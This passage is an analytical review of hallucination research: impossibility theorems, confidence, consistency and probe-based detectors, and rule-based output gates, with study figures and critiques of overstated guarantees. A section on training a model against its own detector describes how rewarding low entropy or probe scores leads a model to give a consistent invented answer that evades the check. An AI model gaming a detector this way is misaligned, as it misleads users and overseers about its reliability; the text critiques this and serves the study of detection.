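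The method in the proof is a program called Rote Memorizer. It stores every training pair, repeats the stored answer when a question matches exactly and otherwise returns an empty string. Let |Σ| be the number of characters in the alphabet, and let n be a length that at most a share ε/2 of questions exceed. With K = |Σ|^(n+1), the proof shows that

m > (2K/ε) ln(K/ε)

training examples are enough to bring the error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − ε over the choice of training data. (The formal proposition has |Σ*|, the infinite number of all possible strings, in place of |Σ|, but the proof uses |Σ|.)

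With 26 letters and a space, questions of at most 20 characters and ε = 1%, the bound is about 1.7 × 10^34 examples, and "what is the capital of france" would be too long to count as a question. A better method would not avoid this problem, since Suzuki and colleagues prove that the data required in the worst case grows exponentially with question length. They don't treat this as a prediction for real models, which can exploit regularities in language. They made almost no assumptions about language because they wanted to answer the diagonal argument on its own terms.

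If every training answer is acceptable and an empty string counts as an abstention, Rote Memorizer never gives a wrong answer, however little data it has. The ε in the theorem then limits how often it fails to answer. The proof resembles the one for the table of capitals and has the same weakness in coverage.

Suzuki and colleagues concede that whether a small error probability is acceptable depends on the use. They point to information theory, where engineers routinely neglect events that they can make arbitrarily improbable. One wrong answer per million might be acceptable for film recommendations but not for drug doses. Their theorem can support a claim that a model's error rate is bounded, but not the stronger claim that the model never hallucinates.

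### Errors that pretraining produces

The work of Adam Kalai and his co-authors is harder for a vendor to dismiss, because it concerns how often models get ordinary facts wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala presented the first result, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, at the 2024 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC). A 2025 preprint from OpenAI extended the analysis to users' questions and abstentions. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in May.

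Their results apply to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a large collection. They assume this text contains no errors. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones. The generative error rate, err, is the probability that the model produces a text from E.

Theorem 1 relates this rate to a simpler task, deciding whether a given text is valid. Half of the test examples are valid texts, drawn as in the training data, and half are errors picked uniformly from E. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier: a text passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If err_iiv is the share of examples that this classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

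err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the model's probability for the group of texts above the threshold and the training distribution's probability for the same group.

The inequality follows from the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If the classifier labels an erroneous text as valid, the model generates that text with probability above 1/|E|, while the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the generative error rate as to the misclassification rate. If the classifier labels valid texts as errors, the model generates those texts with a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, although they may be common in the training distribution. The missing probability must have gone either to texts above the threshold, which is counted in δ, or to errors.

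For example, suppose a person's birthday never occurs in the training data. The plausible responses are 365 dates and "I don't know". The correct date and "I don't know" are valid, and the other 364 dates are errors. We assume that the training distribution always gives the correct date. The table compares a model that guesses uniformly among the dates with one that always abstains.

| | Guesses a date | Says "I don't know" |
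|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate | 50% | 50% |
| Valid responses divided by errors | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| δ | 0 | 100% |
| Lower bound on error | 99.5% | Below zero, so no constraint |
| Actual error | 99.7% | 0% |

Neither model recognises the right date, but the theorem constrains only the one that guesses. The abstaining model is exempt because its probabilities are far from the training distribution's, so δ is as large as it can be.

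Kalai and colleagues treat a small δ as a weak form of calibration. This differs from the usual meaning of calibration, in which answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it rewards accurate prediction of text. If δ were not zero, scaling the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold up or down together would improve the predictions, so training could still improve the model. Later training rewards useful answers and can increase δ. Kalai and colleagues expect a model that does not hallucinate to be poorly calibrated in this sense.

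### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 3 applies this reasoning to arbitrary facts, whose answers follow no pattern that a model could learn. Birthdays are the standard example. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. With probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

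where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. The short version is that the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts seen once. Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Although a model could memorise facts it has seen only once, they matter because they help estimate how often new questions will concern facts it has never seen. The method goes back to Alan Turing. For example, the training data might contain 100 mentions of birthdays, of which 80 concern celebrities with several mentions each and 20 come from obituaries of 20 different people. If one mention is removed at random and treated as the next question, there is a 20% chance that it comes from an obituary, in which case the person does not appear in the remaining 99. So about 20%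 of new questions should concern people who are absent from the training data, and for these the model can only guess or abstain. The 20% is a share of mentions rather than of people.

The correction terms depend heavily on the amount of data. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the bound is about 18.9% for a billion examples and 7.7% for a million. For 10,000 examples it falls below zero, so it gives no information.

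The bound is also close to the best possible. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a method that memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen questions, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise guesses uniformly. With a billion examples, the theorem guarantees that the method's error rate is at most about 20.0%, and δ is exactly zero.

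A low singleton rate does not guarantee a low error rate. Country capitals appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear several times, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store these references.

OpenAI's "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves a separate lower bound for models whose design prevents them from representing the right answer. An older type of model predicts each word from the previous two. It cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", so if the two are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. A better model removes this kind of limit. For example, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered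 "2" or "3", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one.

### Why abstention escapes the bounds

The 2025 preprint from OpenAI has a paragraph headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models after pretraining and before any further training. Its counterexample to inevitability is a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. When it announced the preprint, OpenAI called the inevitability of hallucination a common misconception, because language models can abstain when uncertain. OpenAI employs or has employed three of the four authors and has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but anyone can check the counterexample.

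The theorem does not force a system that can abstain to state falsehoods, but it still limits how many questions the system can answer without error. The singleton rate gives a rough idea of this limit. Without an outside source, any system that answers a question about an unseen person's birthday will almost always be wrong. If 20% of questions concern such people, the system's errors and abstentions on them must add up to nearly 20% of all questions, whatever its calibration. A system that makes no errors can therefore answer only about 80% of all questions.

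In practice, models also decline some questions they could have answered correctly. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA twice, first with the questions alone and then with a note that only correct answers earned credit and that it should guess if unsure. With the note, abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% of questions and wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Correct answers rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%, so abstention had prevented far more wrong answers than right ones.

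Kalavasis and colleagues, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan, have studied the same trade-off for text in general. According to OpenAI's preprint, their work shows that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. These theorems depend on requiring the full range, which a customer-service assistant that gives one safe answer to each question does not have to produce.

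### Undecidable questions, limited computation and contested knowledge

Banerjee and colleagues (2024) argue that people will have to live with hallucinations. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, summarises their two arguments. A model cannot verify all its responses because its training data are incomplete, and detecting every hallucination would require solving the halting problem, which means deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can do this in all cases.

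The argument holds only if one procedure must settle every case. A checker may work for a restricted class of statements, or return "unknown" when it cannot decide. Undecidable questions can also have acceptable answers. Suzuki and colleagues mention the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. A system answers correctly if it says that the hypothesis can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics.

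In *Hallucination Stations* (2025), Sikka and Sikka argue that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, performs only a limited amount of computation for an input of a given length and so cannot complete a task that needs more. The argument assumes that the model must finish the task within that limit, so it does not cover a system that passes the work to other software or declines it.

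Karpowicz describes a model's internal components as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge to contribute to the answer. He lists four desirable properties: the components report truthfully, the combined answer has no more confidence than they supplied, every relevant component takes part, and the answer is the best that their knowledge allows. The current version of the paper calls the limit on achieving all four "conditional". In the auction, the properties conflict when all the components compete over a shared fact. In a second setting, where components give probabilities, the conflict arises only if two of them assign different probabilities to the token that actually came next. A third theorem, about the transformer itself, does not require such a difference but depends on a chosen rule for crediting each component's contribution.

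Even where these conditions hold, the theorem does not show that an answer is false, as Karpowicz himself states. He defines hallucination as excess confidence, which can accompany a true answer. In his example, a model has information that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement but none about how the talks ended, and it can output exactly that. Karpowicz objects that users may find this reply unsatisfying, but a vendor who promises only factuality can accept that.

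### Which claims the theorems refute

The diagonal argument shows that an unaided language model cannot always answer correctly if the problems include every computable function. A model that must always answer will also be wrong on most questions about arbitrary facts that it didn't see in training. OpenAI also notes that some real questions are unanswerable because the information is unavailable or the question is ambiguous. A system that answers them anyway has to guess. The theorems also show that error-free training text would not be enough to stop a calibrated pretrained model from hallucinating.

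The impossibility theorems don't refute a claim about a system that works in a bounded domain, has reliable sources and is allowed to abstain. Most of the advertised systems described earlier fit this description. Dismissing them with "it's mathematically proven that language models hallucinate" repeats the vendors' mistake of quoting a theorem without its conditions.

The theorems still give good reason to expect that the language model inside the product will sometimes produce falsehoods, so the vendor has to show that the rest of the system catches them. A system that relies on abstention needs some signal that distinguishes the answers it should withhold from those it can safely give.

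## Why confidence, consistency and coherence scores do not show truth

Many developers look for signs of truth in internal metrics, which are numbers that software computes from the model's own probabilities, hidden states or repeated outputs without checking outside sources. People can easily mistake a high score for evidence that an output is true. In a forum post that the site's filter rejected, Harcej (2025) infers that a system is "provably stable and trustworthy" because its rules enforce coherence.

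### How developers compute the scores

The simplest score uses token probabilities, which the model computes anyway. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores a sentence by either the average or the largest value of −log p, where p is the probability of each token. If five tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.54 and the largest value is 2.30 (using natural logarithms). The average partly hides the one low-probability token, which might be the date the user asked for.

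There is good reason to expect token probability to help identify accurate statements. After "Lionel Messi is a", the training text makes "footballer" much more probable than "carpenter", but after "John Smith is a", many words are about equally likely. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, and annotators found 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate. When they ranked the sentences by token probability to find the accurate ones, the average precision was 54%, twice that of a random ranking.

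A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, suggest a follow-up question asking for a number from 0 to 1. The reply is also generated text, so it can be wrong too. In a variant called P(True), the developer shows the model its answer alongside some alternatives, asks whether the answer is true, and records the probability the model assigns to "True".

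SelfCheckGPT measures agreement among repeated answers. It generates 20 more responses to the same question with random sampling. In one version, a language model then checks whether each new response supports a given sentence of the original answer. A response counts as 0 if it supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't and 0.5 if the result is unclear, and the sentence's score is the average. If 15 responses support the sentence and five don't, the score is 0.25.

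Semantic entropy, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measures how widely the sampled answers vary in meaning. The software samples several answers, ten in their main experiments, and groups those that entail each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital. It then computes

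SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c),

where P(c) is the probability of meaning c. In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of sampled answers with that meaning. Here is an invented example for a bridge that opened in 1897.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 1897 ten times | 0 |
| 1897 seven times, 1879 twice, 1901 once | 0.80 |
| Ten different years | 2.30 |
| 1879 ten times | 0 |

The last row has the same score as the first, although every answer in it is wrong.

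The grouping step can also go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split a passage into separate claims, generate questions that each claim would answer, and measure the entropy of new answers to those questions.

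A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states to predict whether an answer is right. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token on the way to its prediction. Researchers train the probe on hidden states from many answers that they have marked right or wrong. The marks contain information about the world, but only about the questions in the training set. After training, the probe's score for a new answer depends only on the hidden states.

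"Coherence" and "drift" have no standard definitions, so a claim of "low drift" means little until its author gives the formula. Pesaranghader and Li check whether a model gives the same figure when a question is reworded. In their example, the model gives a company's second-quarter profit as $3.7 billion in one answer and $4.1 billion in another, so at least one must be wrong. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) tracks hidden states from turn to turn of a conversation, measuring how sharply their path bends and how their variance changes. It uses these measurements to control the model's reasoning as it runs. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes DRIFT, a probe that examines how hidden states change from one layer of the network to the next.

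### Two situations with the same score

However elaborate the formula, a simple argument limits what any of these scores can establish about factuality.

1. The score depends only on the model, its input and its sampled outputs (and, for a probe, on a fixed classifier).
2. Whether an answer is true depends on the world.
3. Two situations can have the same model, input and samples but differ in the world, so that the same answer is true in one and false in the other.
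4. The score is then identical in both situations, and any threshold either releases the answer in both or blocks it in both.

Suppose a model finishes training in March, when Anna Berg is mayor of a small town. The town holds an election in June. In July a user asks who the mayor is, and the model answers "Anna Berg" ten times out of ten. The semantic entropy of its answers is zero whether she won or lost, so no threshold on that score can release the answer if it is true and block it if it is false.

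A system could still avoid error by declining every question whose answer might have changed. But the guarantee would then come from the rule for declining, and the system would answer fewer questions.

The argument has exceptions. Its third premise fails for arithmetic, because the product of 17 and 24 is 408 in every possible situation. It also fails for faithfulness when the input includes the documents, because the input and the answer together determine whether the documents support the answer. In these cases a perfect score is logically possible, but only experiments can show how close a real score comes to perfect.

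### Retrieval and the world

This argument seems not to apply when the model uses retrieval. If the software fetches the town's website before the model answers, the input can include the result of the June election. The two situations then have different inputs, so the scores can differ.

This works if the website is up to date. If the town hasn't updated the page since the election, the input is the same whether Berg won or lost, and the same argument applies. The score cannot show that the documents are true and current, so a proof needs that as a separate premise.

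Pesaranghader and Li give an example in which a model states the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25%, the software retrieves a rate of 5.00%, and the mismatch triggers a flag. This check can catch an outdated answer because it compares the answer with an outside source, so it is not an internal metric.

Retrieval can make agreement less informative. If the software places the same outdated page in the input for all ten samples, a model that reads the page correctly will give the same wrong rate ten times. The low entropy would be evidence that the model read the page consistently, but not that the page was right.

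### Whether correlation is enough

Internal metrics carry useful information. A business that can tolerate some errors doesn't need a score to be right in every case. It can reasonably use one if wrong answers score worse often enough to make blocking answers with poor scores worthwhile.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with about 0.69 to 0.70 for ordinary entropy, P(True) and a hidden-state probe.

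A customer cannot tell from an AUROC alone how many wrong answers will get through, because that also depends on the threshold and on how often the model is wrong before filtering. Kalai and colleagues report figures for a specific rule in their *Nature* paper of May 2026. They gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the software released the first answer. Otherwise it returned "I don't know". GPT-4.1 marked the results.

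The paper reports scores, not error counts, but the share of wrong answers can be found by subtraction. With no penalty for errors, the score is the share of questions answered correctly. With a penalty of 1, it is the share correct minus the share wrong. The figures below for correct answers are published. The others are calculated from scores rounded to two decimal places, so they may be slightly off.

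| Model | Right per 100 questions, without and with the check | Wrong per 100 questions, without and with the check | Share of released answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 61 | 28, 9 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49, 42 | 44, 14 | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49, 36 | 47, 15 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 34 | 30, 20 | 37% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model. For GPT-5, it removed about 30 wrong answers and seven right ones per hundred questions, which many businesses would accept. But it missed about a third of the errors from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and two thirds of those from Claude. Claude had declined to answer about a third of the questions before the check, so its remaining errors may have been the more stable ones.

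SimpleQA is deliberately hard, and newer models have replaced all four models, so the percentages are not estimates of error rates for current products. They do show that released answers can be wrong far more often than a reader would expect from the word "consistent".

A vendor might add that its confidence score is calibrated. Pesaranghader and Li recommend expected calibration error for detecting overconfidence because, they say, entropy measures "fail completely" when a model repeats a wrong answer with high certainty. To compute it, a developer groups test answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A group with 92% average confidence and 75% accuracy has a gap of 17 percentage points.

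Measuring calibration requires answers already marked right or wrong, and the result describes groups of answers rather than individual ones. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence, about 50 will be wrong, and the user cannot tell which from the confidence scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination. A model that stated 0% confidence in every answer would have no calibration error if all its answers were wrong, and the largest possible calibration error if they were all correct.

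Their experiment also shows how poorly models judge when to answer. In some runs, they told the models how much credit an abstention would earn, so that answering made sense only above a 75% or 90% chance of being right. Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at both levels, which means that more than a quarter of their attempted answers were wrong at the 75% level and more than a tenth at the 90% level.

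### Errors that models repeat with confidence

A stricter threshold, such as requiring ten matching answers instead of two, helps only if the model's errors vary from one answer to the next. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect such errors, which they call confabulations. They warn that it "does not guarantee factuality", because it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong, for example after learning a common misconception from its training text.

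Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats. They took each model's most probable answer, sampled 15 more, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. They then tested how well several scores distinguished each type of error, self-consistent or not, from correct answers, using four models and two question sets.

| Score | AUROC on errors that vary | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
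|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, tested on the kind of questions it was trained on | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Among the scores that need no training, semantic entropy is the best at detecting errors that vary from sample to sample. But it is about as good as guessing, or worse, at detecting self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. It can be worse because a repeated error has almost no entropy, while some correct answers vary a little and so look less certain.

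Larger models don't appear to solve this. Tan and colleagues compared nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so, and therefore made up a growing share of all errors.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues improved detection in every test on such errors by adding a probe that reads a second model's hidden states as it processes the first model's answer. But if both models finished training before the mayoral election, neither has any information about who won. The two-situations argument applies to any number of models.

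Models can also be confidently wrong about things they usually get right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly all six times it was asked. They put each question in a new setting, such as a message from a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the cases where the model now answered wrongly. For each score, they chose the threshold that made the fewest mistakes in separating these errors from an equal number of correct answers.

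Between 10% and 40% of the errors scored above that threshold, depending on the model and the score. For Mistral-7B with the child's message, the best threshold on the probability of the first answer token was 0.5, and about 20% of the errors exceeded it. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, about 20% of the errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Raising the threshold would catch more errors but also block more correct answers, many of which had low scores.

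These high-certainty errors were not purely random. Simhi and colleagues repeated the test with a story about two students, Alice and Bob. For Mistral on one set of trivia questions, 28% of the questions that produced high-certainty errors in either setting did so in both, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen errors. The study covers only errors on questions that the model could answer correctly, and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so its miss rates may not hold for all hallucinations or for current large models.

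*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why even hidden states fail to reveal some errors. Barack Obama and Chicago often appear together in text. That association can lead a model to say correctly that Obama studied in Chicago, or incorrectly that he was born there. The model recalls a strong association in both cases, so the internal computation looks much the same. When a model invents a birthplace for an obscure person, it recalls no such association, and the computation looks different.

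Cheang and colleagues sorted a model's errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model predicts the answer. If this changed the prediction a lot, they classed the error as associated with the subject. For a Llama model, detectors reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on errors without a strong association, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors. The researchers conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether its answer is true.

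Associated errors were only 16% of all the Llama model's errors, but they were concentrated on well-known subjects. In the most popular group, measured by Wikipedia page views, the model got 48 of every 100 questions wrong, and 14 of those 48 errors (about 29%) were associated errors. If users mostly ask about well-known people and places, a detector would miss a larger share of errors in use than an average over all subjects suggests.

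### Detectors on unfamiliar data

Another weakness of probes is that they depend on the particular set of marked answers used to train them. Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe performed worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy, which needs no marked examples, performed better in this setting.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports a more severe failure, in which both simple probes and leading published detectors performed close to random on data unlike their training data. The published detectors had no clear advantage over the simple probes. The detectors had probably learned features of particular tasks or datasets instead of a general sign of hallucination.

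Tan and colleagues found a milder decline. When they trained a probe on science questions and tested it on trivia, or the reverse, its AUROC on self-consistent errors was 0.69 to 0.79, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 on the kind of questions it was trained on. Both of their datasets consist of short factual questions, while the study that found a steeper decline includes RAGTruth, where the task is to stay faithful to supplied documents. That may account for some of the difference. A vendor's customers will probably ask questions unlike those in either dataset, so the vendor would need to test its detector on its customers' questions.

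Test data can also make a detector look better than it is. *PARALLAX* points out that HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, puts the correct and the hallucinated answer in the same prompt. A detector can then use differences in wording that are unrelated to the model's uncertainty and won't be available when a user receives a single answer.

A detector's catch rate also depends on its threshold. The detector ReDeEP caught a high share of hallucinations on one dataset, but according to the study of generalisation, this was because of its low threshold of about 0.15. A detector that flags every answer catches every hallucination, so a catch rate means little without the share of correct answers that the detector blocks at the same threshold.

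### Training a model against its own detector

All these results come from models that nobody had trained to satisfy the detector. A company that treats the number of flags as a target can end up optimising its models to satisfy the detector, even if it only uses the number to choose between versions of a model. Kalai and colleagues observe that developers effectively optimise evaluation scores throughout development by choosing data, architecture and algorithms.

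Suppose version A gives 10 wrong answers per 100 questions and the detector catches 8 of them. Version B gives 15 wrong answers, but more of them are confident and the detector catches only 6. If the detector flags no correct answers, B has fewer flags, and a developer who chooses by flag count will release it. Users would receive 9 undetected errors per 100 questions instead of 2.

Training a model directly on the score can improve the score without making the answers more accurate. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and picks one of 365 dates at random. The semantic entropy of its answers is about 5.9 (the natural logarithm of 365). If developers reward low entropy, the model can get the full reward by always answering "4 March". Its entropy falls to zero, but its chance of being right is still one in 365. Always answering "I don't know" would get the same reward,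 so rewarding low entropy does not favor the honest answer. If another part of the training rewards attempted answers, the training as a whole favors the invented date.

Entropy was useful before training because scattered answers were a sign of missing information. After training, that correlation would be gone for such questions, because the model would answer consistently while still lacking the information.

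A probe has the same problem, since training can change the hidden states it measures without making the answers true. *PARALLAX* proposes also using the direction that the DRIFT probe detects to steer the model, by shifting its hidden states. Steering might improve the answers, but a lower score from the same probe afterwards would be weak evidence of that, because steering changes what the probe measures. Showing an improvement would require checking the answers against the facts.

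Training on answers marked right or wrong, instead of on a detector's score, avoids rewarding confident falsehoods, but some errors remain hard to train away. Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse questions they had answered wrongly and to keep answering those they had got right. The models then refused 82% of the test questions that drew errors without a strong association, but only 33% of those that drew associated errors. The hidden states that make associated errors hard to detect also seem to make them hard to unlearn.

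Developers who want to train with an internal metric can compute it on a frozen copy of the original model and use the score to label the questions that the new model should decline. The new model can't lower the score by changing its answers. But if the frozen copy gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, the metric will still label that question as one to answer.

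## What a rule-based gate establishes

A rule-based gate uses ordinary code, rather than a model's internal signals, to check each output against fixed rules and then release or block it. When the gate blocks an output, the system usually abstains, tries again or refers the question to a person. Gates need little computing power, and when one makes a mistake, an engineer can find the rule responsible. They also give the same result every time they check the same output, and some advocates treat this consistency as a guarantee of truth.

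### Kinds of rule

Most gates combine a few simple rules. The examples below come from an invented assistant that answers questions about medicines.

| Rule | What a pass establishes | A bad answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Format or schema | The output has the required fields, types and ranges | A dose of 50 mg where the right dose is 5 mg |
| Citation exists | A register of publications lists the cited article | A real article about a different drug |
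| Quotation appears in its source | The quoted words occur in the document | "Reduced mortality", from a sentence that goes on to say that a larger trial found no effect |
| List of allowed sources | The source is on the list | Withdrawn advice from an approved health agency |
| Knowledge-graph constraint | The statement matches a stored fact, or breaks no stored rule | A statement that matches a wrong entry |
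| Threshold on a score | The score is high enough | An error that the score does not measure |

FirstPrinciples, which develops a citation-checking pipeline called CiteVerify, separates the question of whether a source exists from the question of whether it supports the claim it is cited for. Answering the second question requires interpreting both texts, and a developer who uses a language model to do that is no longer applying a fixed rule.

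### The gate argument and its missing premise

The case for a gate often takes this form:

1. Every released output passed gate G.
2. G is deterministic, so the same output always gets the same verdict.
3. Therefore, no released output is a hallucination.

Engineers can make both premises true by construction. They can arrange the software so that no text reaches the user except through G, and they can write G as fixed code with no random choices. But a gate that releases everything also satisfies both premises. The argument needs a further premise, soundness:

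for every input x and output y, if G releases y, then y ∈ V(x).

If G is sound, the conclusion follows whether or not G is deterministic. A sound gate would remain sound even if it blocked some good answers at random. Determinism only makes a gate's mistakes repeatable, so a deterministic gate that releases a false sentence once will release it every time.

How to establish a gate's soundness depends on the specification V. If V consists of all texts that follow a certain data format, a programmer can prove soundness from the code. Proof checkers are gates of this kind for formal statements. If V consists of the true statements about medicines, establishing soundness requires evidence about medicines as well as the code.

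### A gate with no false rejections

Ancestor is a rule-based citation checker that its developer tested in a preliminary simulation in 2026. Each citation starts with 100 points and loses points for its age, its web domain and signs of conspiratorial content. Ancestor accepts the citation if enough points remain.

In one run, the developer used only citations that a person had checked, and the gate accepted all of them. This shows that it didn't reject good citations, but not whether it could catch bad ones. A second run drew 100 citations at random from a mixture of verified and fabricated entries, with these approximate results:

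| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 19 | 33 |
| Verified | 0 | 48 |

Every citation the gate rejected was fabricated, a precision of 1.00. But it caught only 19 of the 52 fabricated citations, a recall of 0.37. Of the 81 citations it accepted, 33 (about 41%) were fabricated. Soundness depends on whether the accepted citations are real, so perfect precision in rejection doesn't establish it.

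The 41% figure depends on how many of the tested citations were fabricated. If only 5% were fabricated and the gate caught the same share of them, about 3% of accepted citations would be fabricated. The data were also artificial, because the developer made up the fabricated entries by hand and they differed in age from the verified ones. The rules targeted conspicuous misinformation, and fabricated health claims without obvious warning signs often passed. The study has not been peer-reviewed, and its developer presents it as a test of the mechanism. The developer also recommends a third label, "unresolved", for citations that the rules give no reason to trust or reject.

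### The Licensing Oracle

The Licensing Oracle, from Ackermann and Emanuilov, is stricter than Ancestor because it requires positive support for each claim. It uses a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Colorado River, length, 2,334 km". The main test used a graph of 118,047 facts about American rivers, mostly from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia.

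The software first retrieves part of the graph and gives it to a language model, which writes an answer. A separate program extracts the claims from the answer. The gate then looks up each claim in the graph and applies seven constraints, for example that a river's length is positive and its source is higher than its mouth. If any claim fails, the system replies "I don't know". Most of the protection comes from the lookup, because the constraints exclude impossible values but not ordinary errors, such as an incorrect length of 233 km.

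Ackermann and Emanuilov report an abstention precision of 1.0, meaning that the graph failed to support the claim every time the system abstained. They are wrong to write that this "guarantees that no false claims are made", because a gate can be correct every time it blocks a claim and still release false ones, as Ancestor illustrates.

The other headline result, a false-answer rate of zero on questions whose answers the graph does not support, is more relevant. To answer one of these questions wrongly, the system would have to release a claim that is missing from the graph, which the gate is designed to block. If the extractor makes no errors, as the evaluation assumes, the rule itself produces a rate of zero. The result therefore shows that the gate releases only claims that are in the graph, but it does not show that the graph's claims about rivers are true.

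The assumption about extraction matters because, in the published pseudocode, the system checks the extracted claims in a loop and then releases the whole answer. If the extractor finds no claims, the answer goes out unchecked. The test also seems easier than free conversation, because the paper gives the chance of a correct guess as 20% "for five options", which suggests multiple-choice questions.

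Another result seems inconsistent with the guarantee. The system rejected only 50% of the claims that violated its constraints, although the pseudocode should block all of them. The paper does not explain the difference.

The gate may still have been useful. The system answered 89.1% of 16,626 questions correctly, and if it gave no false answers, it must have abstained on the rest. Ordinary retrieval, which had no way to abstain, got 89.5% of 23,781 questions right and about 10.5% wrong. Replacing those errors with "I don't know" would be an improvement. But the two systems were tested on different numbers of questions, each test was run only once, and the paper doesn't report how often the system abstained.

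The graph's developers acknowledge as a weakness that a language model supplied about 15% of its attributes, mainly alternative names and missing measurements. If that model invented a river's discharge rate, the gate would approve it. The test might also mark it correct, because the questions came from the same data.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) later stated the result more strongly, describing the gate as determining "whether a factual claim is true" and concluding that hallucination "can only be eliminated" through external validation and abstention. The experiments measured agreement with two graphs, one about rivers and one about philosophers. Those experiments cannot show that no other method would work, and the original paper concedes that alternative architectures remain possible.

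### HALO

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță et al.) presents HALO, a system that surrounds a language model with six layers. The system retrieves approved documents, restricts the workflow, checks outputs, abstains when support is weak, logs each step and monitors quality over time.

The gate's fixed rules work best on values that a model copies from a document. Suppose an insurance form contains "Total Due: €1,234.56". In the paper's example, an amount gets 0.30 for an exact match in the text, 0.40 for appearing beside the expected label, 0.15 for a valid format and 0.15 for a plausible size. The correct amount scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and returns €1,243.56, that amount scores only 0.30, for its format and size.

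This check is sensible and doesn't depend on the model's confidence. But if the model returned a different amount printed elsewhere on the form, the same weights would give it 0.60, and whether it passed would depend on the threshold. If the claimant had inflated the total, the inflated figure would score 1.00, because the check measures faithfulness to the form.

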